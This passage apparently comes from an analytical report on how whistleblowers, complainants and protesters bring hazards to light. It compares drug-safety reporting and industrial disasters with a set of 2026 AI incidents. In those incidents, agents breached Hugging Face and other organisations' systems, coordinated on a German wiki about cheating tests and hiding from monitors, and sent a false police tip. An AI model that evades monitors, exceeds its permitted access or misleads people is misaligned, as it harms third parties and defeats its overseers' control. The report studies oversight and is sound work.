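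The named cases provide little evidence about frontier models. Krupski worked on cars, Frances Haugen disclosed documents about Facebook's effects on its users, and Jack Poulson objected to a censored search engine. AIWI says in its announcement that the named whistleblowers tried internal channels first, but its case list shows this for only four of the six. It lists Haugen and the "Right to Warn" group as having used external channels from the start.

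Of the 16 anonymous cases on AIWI's published list, seven concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic. By a rough count, four are about harmful chatbot output or the rules that permitted it, and one is about OpenAI's shorter safety tests. The other 11 cover matters such as military contracts, staff departures, unpublished economic research and a delayed data-centre project. Some of the sources didn't work at a lab. For instance, the account of how xAI won a Pentagon contract came from a former Pentagon official. None of the 16 cases describes a specific model escaping its developers' control.

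Confidentiality probably explains much of this. An employee can say that AI might kill everyone without revealing a trade secret, and can describe a shorter testing schedule without explaining how a model works. To show that a particular model deceives its monitors, they would have to disclose test records and perhaps details of the model's design, which labs guard most closely. Even the "Right to Warn" signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets. As a result, employees have supplied good evidence about company practice and staff opinion, while most of the technical detail about the escapes of summer 2026 came from OpenAI's own report and the investigators it let in.

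## Complaints from users, neighbours and victims

Hugging Face could announce the July intrusion because it had a security team and detailed computer logs, which most people who complain about a technology don't have. A patient who develops jaundice a month after starting a new drug usually can't tell whether the drug, a virus or something else has damaged her liver. Her complaint is weak evidence by itself, but a regulator that receives many like it can learn a lot by comparing them.

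### Turning complaints into a signal

Drug regulators keep databases of reports of suspected side effects. The number of reports about a drug is a poor measure of how dangerous it is, because widely used drugs attract more reports and most side effects are never reported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

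Regulators partly get around this by working out what share of a drug's reports mention a particular reaction, then comparing it with the share for other drugs. The result is the proportional reporting ratio:

[a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

- a is the number of reports about the drug that mention the reaction.
- b is the number of reports about the drug that mention only other reactions.
- c is the number of reports about all other drugs that mention the reaction.
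- d is the number of reports about all other drugs that mention only other reactions.

Suppose a database contains 100 reports about a new drug, 20 of which mention liver injury, and 10,000 reports about all other drugs, 200 of which mention it. Then a is 20, b is 80, c is 200 and d is 9,800. Liver injury makes up 20% of the reports about the new drug and 2% of the rest, so the ratio is 10.

A ratio of 10 means that something about the drug, its patients or the people reporting needs an explanation. It doesn't mean that the drug makes liver injury ten times as likely, since nobody has counted the people who took it and stayed well. Under-reporting alone doesn't distort the ratio. If only 6% of reactions of every kind reach the database, all four numbers shrink in proportion and the ratio is still 10.

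In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001), Evans, Waller and Davis tested the method on 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain. They counted a signal when there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and a statistical test indicated that chance was an unlikely explanation. Of the 481 signals they found, about 70% were already known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness, and 17% needed further investigation. Detecting known side effects gave doctors no new warning, but it showed that the method could find real side effects.

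The method can also miss a hazard. If the database in the example gains 1,000 liver injury reports about an older drug known for them, c rises to 1,200 out of 11,000 reports. The ratio for the new drug falls from 10 to about 1.8, below the usual threshold, although nothing about the new drug has changed. Publicity can also inflate the ratio, since a newspaper story about liver injury will prompt more people to report it.

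Avery and colleagues' *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions to the UK 'Yellow Card Scheme'* (2011) examined whether patients' reports added useful information to the national system for reporting side effects, where doctors had written most reports for decades. It covered 26,129 reports from the two years after October 2005, about a fifth of them from patients. Patients described their reactions in more detail than health professionals did, and more often explained how a reaction had affected their lives. The share of serious reactions was similar in both groups.

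Adding the patients' reports to the professionals' produced more new potential signals than it removed. Some signals disappeared because the extra reports changed the ratio used to detect them. The new signals included 47 serious reactions that were missing from the drugs' official product information. These were leads to investigate, not confirmed side effects, but they are good evidence that people without training notice things that experts don't report.

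### Aberfan

A complaint also needs a recipient who takes outsiders seriously. On 21 October 1966, a tip of colliery waste run by the National Coal Board, a state-owned company, slid down a mountainside onto the Welsh village of Aberfan. It killed 144 people, including 116 children, most of whom were at the village's junior school.

Villagers had worried about the tips for years and had complained to their local council about flooding. In August 1963 a council engineer wrote that the waste was so fluid, and the slope so steep, that it couldn't stay in place during heavy rain. The council passed its concerns to the Coal Board, whose officials reassured it. In 1965 mothers sent a petition about the flooding through the school's headteacher. The engineer wrote his letter more than three years before the disaster, which left enough time to stop using the tip or even to move the school.

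The sociologist Barry Turner used Aberfan as one of three cases in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976). The others were a 1968 collision between a train and a heavy road transporter at Hixon in England, and a 1973 fire at a leisure centre on the Isle of Man. Turner read the official inquiry reports to find out what had gone wrong in the years before each disaster, a span he called the incubation period.

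Organisations repeatedly disregarded complaints from people outside the organisation. Their officials assumed that they understood the hazard better than outsiders did, so they answered with vague or misleading statements. Before the Hixon collision, the haulage company that owned the transporter wrote to British Railways about a near miss at another automatic crossing and received a dismissive reply.

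Turner also noticed that the people of Aberfan had partly misidentified the danger. They thought it came from tailings, the very fine waste left after washing coal, and believed they had dealt with the problem once they had an assurance that the Board would stop tipping tailings. But the tip stood on a spring and remained dangerous. An official could have faulted the technical explanation in the complaints, yet the complainants were right that the tip might come down. A complaint is therefore better evidence that someone should investigate than evidence of the cause.

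Turner chose cases that ended in disaster, so his three cases can't show how often organisations ignore complaints that turn out to be groundless. The Coal Board presumably received many groundless complaints too.

### The General Motors ignition switch

General Motors fitted some of its small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, and the airbags lost the power they needed to inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million of them. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

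The New York Times counted more than 260 complaints over 11 years to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, about GM cars that suddenly switched off while someone was driving. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed an investigation into airbags that had failed to inflate in the Chevrolet Cobalt, one of the affected models. A review panel declined because it saw no clear trend. The agency reconsidered in 2010 and again did not open an investigation.

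An engine that died and an airbag that didn't inflate seemed like unrelated problems. Only someone who knew that one switch could cause both would have understood the hazard. A ratio like the one for drugs wouldn't necessarily have helped, because it compares categories that someone has already chosen. If officials count stalling and airbag failures separately, each may look fairly ordinary.

In 2007 the regulator, NHTSA, received a report from a Wisconsin state trooper who had investigated a fatal Cobalt crash and connected the airbag failure with the position of the ignition switch. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts*, a 2015 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that staff had overlooked the report. The audit also found that a single employee did the first screening of every consumer complaint, hundreds a day, and set aside about nine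 in ten.

The explanation finally came out after Brooke Melton died in her Cobalt in 2010 and her parents sued GM. An engineer working for their lawyer compared the switch from her car with a newer one and found that GM had changed the part without changing its number. Unlike the regulator, the family had only one case to concentrate on and a court that could make GM hand over documents.

### Chatbots and mental health

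Users of released AI models can detect problems quickly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and people soon posted examples of it flattering them and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that some of its own testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had released the update because other tests and a trial with users looked good. The public complaints partly repeated the testers' doubts, but they prompted OpenAI to withdraw the update when those doubts had not stopped its release.

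Harm that develops gradually in private conversations is harder to detect. According to Wired, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, received 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT between November 2022 and August 2025. Most concerned ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. In seven, people blamed the chatbot for severe delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. An official could easily have dismissed these seven, partly because someone having delusions is a poor witness to what caused them.

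OpenAI had much better data. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is roughly 560,000 people a week, out of about 800 million. Many of them would have been ill anyway, and the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. But a regulator with seven complaints had no way to learn that the company could find hundreds of thousands of conversations worth studying.

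Lawsuits by bereaved families got more attention. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI. The same day, OpenAI said it would soon introduce parental controls, and did so about five weeks later. The FTC opened an inquiry into seven companies in September, and in October California passed a law on companion chatbots. The law requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by a violation sue. In November Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats.

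The families probably deserve much of the credit for these changes, though journalists and campaigners also pressed for them. The complaints came too late for their own children, but they were an early warning for other companies' users, since Garcia sued about six months before Adam Raine died. OpenAI had no legal duty to study a complaint about a competitor's chatbot, whereas drug regulators collect reports about every company's products in one place.

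### How the 2026 intrusions came to light

AI agents can also harm people who have never used them. In 2026, several companies' agents reached outsiders' computers and websites, and how much the victims helped to discover this varied widely.

| Incident | When it happened | How someone noticed | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | July | Hugging Face's own monitoring | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
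| Anthropic models in three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic searched its old test records | Anthropic on 30 July |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | From May | The moderator deleted their pages in June; outside researchers recognised them in late August | The researchers and Reuters on 4 September |
| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | May | A testing contractor told AI developers in late July | A newspaper report in September, which Google confirmed |
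| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Anthropic found it on 28 September | Police and Anthropic in October |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the intrusion through its monitoring, which uses AI to separate real threats from routine activity. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to run a freely available model on its own computers instead. A smaller victim might not have been able to detect, report or analyse the attack.

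OpenAI didn't recognise its own agents at first. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the evidence the next day. The alert suggests that the company might eventually have found the cause without a complaint, but by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach publicly.

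Hugging Face's account of the break-in also let outsiders check OpenAI's account. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies' first descriptions differed materially. When OpenAI took responsibility, it said it expected such incidents to become more common.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, after two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July. The researchers said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. These records revealed far more than any complaint could have. But OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which excluded a separate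 breach of its own infrastructure. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the researcher David Krueger said that groups like METR have to stay on good enough terms with the company to keep their access.

The most valuable effect of Hugging Face's disclosure may have been on other labs, because it helped to uncover incidents that the victims could not have complained about. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 past test runs. Anthropic began on 23 July, found three organisations whose systems its models had entered, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Two of the victims had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had trouble reaching the third.

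Anthropic's search was also incomplete. In August, while preparing records for METR, the company found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. The January victim's systems had been open to the same kind of intrusion for about seven months before Anthropic discovered that it had caused one.

Google took longer to disclose its cases. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests, informed the relevant AI developers in late July. Google publicly confirmed its three cases in September, after the Wall Street Journal had written about them. Google says it made sure the three companies knew.

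### The German wiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German website about programming that anyone can edit. OpenAI's agents began using it in May 2026 as a message board, where they exchanged advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. The agents made more than 15,000 edits. The moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents responded by making backup pages.

The moderator had noticed a problem, but nobody publicly identified the cause until late August, when outside researchers, including Sydney Von Arx of the nonprofit Nightingale, searched the internet for traces of unauthorised AI agents. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, describe how the researchers connected the edits to OpenAI. The edits came at superhuman speed and concerned the kind of technical problems that AI companies use in tests.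 About half the accounts had names that suggested a link with OpenAI, and public server logs pointed to computing services that OpenAI sometimes uses.

The researchers were lucky that names like "OpenAIResearcher" hinted at the agent's origin. An agent trying harder to conceal its origin would have avoided such names, and the researchers would have had to rely on much less direct evidence.

Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had known even earlier. In June, they had found visits to the wiki from internet addresses associated with OpenAI, after which the agents' posts fell sharply, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times*. OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after Reuters published the story. It said it had considered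 the incident similar to misbehaviour it had already described in safety reports, and that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such cases. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

An agent mentioned the moderator's deletions on 19 June, about three weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. A complaint that reached a regulator with the right expertise that week could have been an early warning that OpenAI's agents were getting around their restrictions and coordinating on the open internet. It would have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to ask what else the company's agents were doing, though it wouldn't have been a warning of the intrusion itself, because a different model seems to have written the wiki posts.

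After the Hugging Face intrusion, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI asking whether it knew of similar cases, Nolan reports. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. Researchers kept searching after the wiki story and found more affected sites (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has since been reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations they affected, according to KJZZ.

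Koch (2026) concludes from this record, in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that companies under voluntary rules share only what they want to. This fits the wiki case well but Anthropic's search less well, because Anthropic reported intrusions that neither victims nor journalists had discovered. However, Anthropic started looking only after a competitor was embarrassed.

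### A tip that went to spam

In Philadelphia, no complaint was made because nobody noticed anything wrong. On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders and falsely claimed that it might have information about a case.

The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website went to spam and never reached a detective. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, stopped the automated testing and told the police on 7 October. That was 81 days after Claude sent the tip. The police did not find it in their records until then, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*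 (2026).

The spam filter caught the false tip, so no detective wasted time on it, but nobody had the chance to read it and wonder where it came from. Even an attentive detective would probably have taken it for a hoax by a human. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and told the company to strengthen its safeguards, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

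### Public incident databases

An AI counterpart to the drug databases would help connect complaints like these. The closest equivalents are public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's monitor of AI news. A typical entry in the AI Incident Database lists the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system, the parties it harmed and the number of reports behind the entry. An entry from May 2026 about a law firm's use of Claude had two reports behind it.

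These databases mostly collect events that journalists have already covered, so they draw attention to known problems more than they detect new ones. They can still show that a failure thought to be isolated has happened before, which is the information the officials looking at the Cobalt needed.

However, nobody can calculate a meaningful reporting ratio from these complaints. Companies keep most user complaints private, and newspapers choose striking stories. If one chatbot accounts for half of the press reports about delusions, it may be more dangerous than its competitors or just better known. Calculating a ratio would require at least a large set of ordinary complaints about many models, all sorted in the same way.

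Automated entries can also duplicate and misdate incidents. The OECD's monitor has two entries for the German wiki incident, both from 4 September and both with AI-written summaries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the incident to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. The agents arrived in May 2026. A researcher who trusted the entries would count two incidents and conclude that OpenAI's agents had been escaping for much longer than they had.

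### Rights to complain about AI

California's SB 53, which protects some lab employees who report dangers, also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a channel for anyone to report a "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. The law requires the office to review reports from AI companies but only permits it to review those from the public.

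Most of the people in this section couldn't have used the channel successfully, because the law's definition mostly requires death, injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer, but an outsider would rarely have evidence of that. Neither the moderator of DseWiki nor the Philadelphia police had suffered anything close to these harms. A person whose relative became delusional after months with a chatbot would also struggle to meet the definition. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws wouldn't cover the wiki and Hugging Face incidents.

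The form's last question is also hard for victims to answer. Hugging Face couldn't have answered it on 16 July, because it didn't yet know that the model came from OpenAI, let alone that OpenAI was using it internally. A useful channel would let victims describe the effect and leave the authority to look for the cause, much as drug regulators do with patients' reports.

*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 July, the day OpenAI took responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a more general, voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. The system would give a cooperative company somewhere to send its findings, but it wouldn't have required OpenAI to mention the wiki.

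The EU's AI Act gives people broader rights. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim or show that anyone has died. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision. Under Article 86, people can also demand an explanation of certain decisions that a company or public body has made about them using a high-risk AI system, although the EU has postponed most of its rules for those systems.

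Article 89 gives businesses that build products on someone else's general-purpose model a right to complain directly to the EU's AI Office. They have to describe the facts and explain which rules they think the model's provider has broken. The owner of a website that an agent breaks into doesn't have this right unless they also build on the model, so they have to use Article 85 or the office's general complaint tool.

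The Act also requires companies with the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, within 15 days in most cases and within two days for the most severe, according to Nolan. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki, but wouldn't say when. In *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, says the office should get access to models and run its own evaluations rather than rely on companies to report themselves. If OpenAI reported only after the press did, the moderator's deletions in June were the best chance anyone outside the company had to raise the alarm sooner.

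### Hazards without a victim

Every complaint in this section needed someone outside the company to notice an effect, and most also needed someone to link it to a cause. Users of a released chatbot can notice its effects and know whose product they are using, but the victim of an escaped agent may see only odd edits or a stolen password. Even Hugging Face, which was unusually well equipped, depended on OpenAI to identify the attacker.

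A hazard that stays inside a lab has no outside victim to complain about it. Outsiders recognised OpenAI's agents on the wiki only because the agents used a public website, and they would have had nothing to report if the agents had used only OpenAI's own servers.

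## What protest reveals and what it only makes louder

Protest usually draws attention to hazards that someone else has already detected, because protesters mostly know only what others have published. The best evidence that protest can also reveal hazards is a dispute over American nuclear reactors in the early 1970s, when a few outsiders got government experts to describe in public the doubts they had expressed in private.

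### The reactor cooling hearings

A reactor's core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the used fuel is intensely radioactive. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must refill the core within about a minute, before the fuel rods start to rupture. In late 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, tested a small model of such a system in Idaho. Escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The AEC relied on computer programs to judge real reactors, and such programs had not predicted this.

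In spring 1971 Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties, noticed an official announcement giving the public 30 days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts. Primack and von Hippel's *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1974) describes how he joined forces with the Union of Concerned Scientists, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which filed the request hours before the deadline. In June the AEC adopted interim rules for emergency cooling that every reactor already running or awaiting a licence could satisfy. The group heard about the Idaho tests from activists in Chicago and published a report on them in July, which made the national television news that evening. Up to this point the group was amplifying a known problem, which the AEC had already reported to Congress.

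In November Ford and two physicists, Henry Kendall and James MacKenzie, visited the government's Oak Ridge laboratory and found that its reactor experts shared many of their doubts. The AEC called a national hearing, which opened in January 1972, to avoid fighting over emergency cooling at one plant after another. The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, eighteen electricity companies and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups (Ford and Kendall, 1974). AEC employees served as the hearing board.

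The AEC refused to let the citizens' groups subpoena documents or witnesses. But when it faced a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, it overruled its board and released most of the internal memos that the groups' lawyer, Myron Cherry, had asked for. In one memo, written four weeks before the AEC adopted the interim rules, senior safety official Morris Rosen and his deputy warned that nobody could predict the performance of emergency cooling well enough to base reactor licensing on it.

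During cross-examination, Cherry asked whether any member of the task force behind the rules could not personally support its testimony, and Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He said that if one variable in the calculations was 20% lower, which was within the uncertainty of measurement, a cooling system that passed the rules might fail to prevent a meltdown. The head of the task force disagreed, but conceded that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did. P. L. Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge scientist, then testified that many of his colleagues had similar concerns. Asked to back this up, he read out 28 names. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, said that AEC headquarters had inhibited his laboratory from openly discussing its views on safety.

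This revealed to the public, and apparently even to the AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, that the scientific basis of the rules was in doubt. A trade newspaper reported that Schlesinger was upset to find this out after his staff had assured him that the basis was sound.

Cross-examination and access to documents brought this out, and the size of the crowd had little to do with it. A witness under cross-examination has to answer, and a lawyer who holds the agency's own memos can tell when the answer leaves something out. The citizens' groups got those memos because the law entitled them to government documents. If ten thousand people had marched on the AEC's headquarters instead, the agency could have repeated that its rules were safe, and Lauben would have had no occasion to raise his hand. The groups' numbers probably helped in other ways, such as paying for the case, and publicity made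 the AEC's position harder to defend. The hearing also gave insiders somewhere to send information, and many more documents arrived in unmarked envelopes.

Some of the insiders seem to have suffered for speaking openly. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory position just as the hearing began. Haire lost his job as safety manager after testifying, though officials denied that this was a reprisal.

Despite what it revealed, the hearing changed the rules little. In autumn 1972, before it ended, the AEC told local licensing boards to disregard emergency cooling and proceed with seventeen new plants. It also refused a petition to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power, a decision that Judge Robinson (1975) later reviewed in a federal appeals court. The final rules, issued in December 1973, were only slightly stricter than the interim ones. The AEC's safety research changed more. A new chairman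 took it away from the official who had neglected it, and that official resigned within weeks.

According to the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, without a major release of dangerous radiation. The operators had mistakenly turned down the emergency cooling, so the accident showed that a core could melt but didn't test the critics' fear that emergency water would fail to reach the core after a large pipe broke.

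### Gene splicing in Cambridge

When residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, protested against recombinant DNA research in 1976, the possible hazard was already public knowledge. They feared that a laboratory combining genes from different organisms might create a dangerous microbe and let it escape. Scientists had raised such risks themselves and had voluntarily stopped some experiments. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict guidelines. Sixteen journalists attended, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

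Fewer people knew that Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the research in the middle of their city. A local weekly newspaper published an exposé, and the city council held two hearings before overflowing crowds. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written by activist scientists involved in the dispute, reports that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the experiments that federal guidelines classed as more dangerous. The council also set up a citizens' board to advise it.

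The board had seven members, according to Cambridge Day, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. None of them had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard arguments from both sides as a jury would, and agreed that the research should continue, with conditions. In February 1977 the council adopted their proposals unanimously. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that even the mayor, who had fought for a ban, voted in favour.

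The dispute delayed the riskier experiments by about seven months and led Cambridge to adopt its own safety rules. It made residents aware of Harvard's plans but added little to what biologists already knew about the danger. The biologists had been disagreeing openly for more than a year, so there was much less for questioning to expose than at the reactor hearing, where it had revealed a disagreement that officials were hiding.

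The federal government relaxed its rules over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared hazard didn't appear, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). This doesn't make a seven-month delay unreasonable, because nobody had that experience in 1976.

### Genetically modified crops

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops brought about much more change than the Cambridge dispute, though it revealed less. In *Go Mobilize*, Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, studied the campaign for lessons about AI. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians.

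Activists had questioned the safety of GM crops since the 1980s with little success. Then, between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Harrison attributes much of the change to hostile press coverage and to events such as the outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. These events had no logical connection with GM food and gave people no new evidence about its safety.

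The British supermarket chain Iceland abandoned GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other major chains had followed by the spring of 1999. That June, five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which started an unofficial European moratorium that lasted for years. In 2018, European farmers grew GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

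The feared harm to people who eat the crops has not appeared either. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed hundreds of studies and found no substantiated evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. They did find that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem for farmers.

In a companion piece, *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023), Harrison estimated that protest made Europe's moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely, and national bans on CFCs 5 to 25 points more likely. These are personal judgements, based on a few hours' reading for most of the cases, and he chose cases in which protest might have mattered. But if they are even roughly right, protest had more influence over crops that turned out to be safe to eat than over CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer. Whether a campaign succeeds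 is therefore very weak evidence of whether the hazard is real.

### Why some companies yield sooner

Protesters can also put pressure on a company directly. Brayden King and Sarah Soule tested whether this affects share prices, using 342 protests against publicly traded US companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. For each company they calculated an abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain:

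abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here a and b describe how the share usually moved relative to the market, based on the 239 days before the study period. If the market's movement implied a 2% rise and the share rose by only 1%, the abnormal return was −1%. King and Soule added up these daily differences from 20 days before each protest to five days after it, because investors often hear about a protest in advance.

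On average, shares fell about 1% below the expected level. When King and Soule left out cases in which other major news, such as a takeover or lawsuit, could have moved the price, the average fall was 0.4%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $40 million. A loss of that size would interest its managers but is unlikely to frighten them.

Press coverage mattered more than the number of protesters. Each additional paragraph in the New York Times was associated with a further fall of about 0.1 percentage points, while the size of the crowd and the presence of a boycott had no detectable effect. Companies that had already received heavy coverage saw smaller falls, perhaps because investors had little left to learn about them. AI labs are in the news every day, so investors probably learn almost nothing from another march outside their offices.

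Protests about consumer issues lowered share prices by 5.6 percentage points more than protests about most other subjects, and protests about labour issues lowered them by 4.1 points more. Companies need customers and workers to earn money. According to King (2011), protests influence organisations mainly by disrupting their resources and routines. During the 1960 sit-ins against racial segregation in Greensboro, North Carolina, a Woolworth's manager said the protests had cost the store about $200,000 and that profits had halved. The store eventually agreed to integrate.

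Supermarkets gave way on GM food quickly because shoppers could go to a competitor the same week, and because a supermarket could replace a few ingredients without changing its business. Monsanto, which made GM seeds, sold them to farmers rather than shoppers and would have had to give up an important product.

In 2023, Harrison doubted that consumer pressure could stop AI development because the labs were losing money in pursuit of long-term goals, people used AI in too many ways to boycott it easily, and many used it for free. The labs now have far more paying customers, which weakens the first reason. But someone boycotting ChatGPT still has no direct influence over a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Harrison thought campaigns might win narrower changes, and pointed out that in 2018 Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after about 3,000 employees objected.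 That pressure came from people Google needed to do the work.

### Marches against AI labs

Protests about AI safety have been small. A London march that PauseAI helped organise in early 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. Another group, Stop the AI Race, has organised several marches in San Francisco.

Estimates of turnout at the July march vary. Financial Express (2026) reported about 400 people, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported more than 200. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) gave no exact figure. The number for March comes from the organiser.

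| Date in 2026 | Where protesters gathered in San Francisco | Turnout | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Nearly 200 | Each lab should commit to a pause if the others do |
| 11 July | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | More than 200, perhaps 400 | The same commitment, and an international agreement that includes China |
| 17 September | OpenAI, Anthropic and City Hall | About two dozen, or "dozens" | A pause, a global treaty and a local state of emergency |
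| 20 October | OpenAI, with rallies across 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen | A freeze on AI development, and rules from Congress |

The July march began outside OpenAI's headquarters on the same day the company's models began breaking into Hugging Face. The marchers had no way of knowing this, and the public didn't hear about the intrusion for another five days. The marchers' general warning was reasonable, but it couldn't have helped anyone stop the attack.

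In September the protesters again got their information from the company. OpenAI had recently disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*. The marchers also urged employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to quit and campaign for international limits. If employees did quit, the labs would lose some of their internal critics.

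Turnout is a poor measure of how worried people are. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters only nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. But the September march was on a Thursday and the July one on a Saturday, which may explain much of the difference in turnout.

The October rally was part of a campaign called "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reports that its organiser, Irreplaceable, was a new nonprofit founded by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions. This broader alliance may give the movement more political influence, but signs about water and unelected technology companies made its message less specific to model safety.

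Marchers had demanded since March that each lab agree to pause if its competitors did, and in September the heads of several labs endorsed a slowdown. The marches may have helped change the labs' position, but Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already spoken favourably of a collective pause in January. The summer's intrusions and Coxon's resignation also came between the first march and the September statements, and nobody has separated their effects from that of the marches.

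### Google's late safety report

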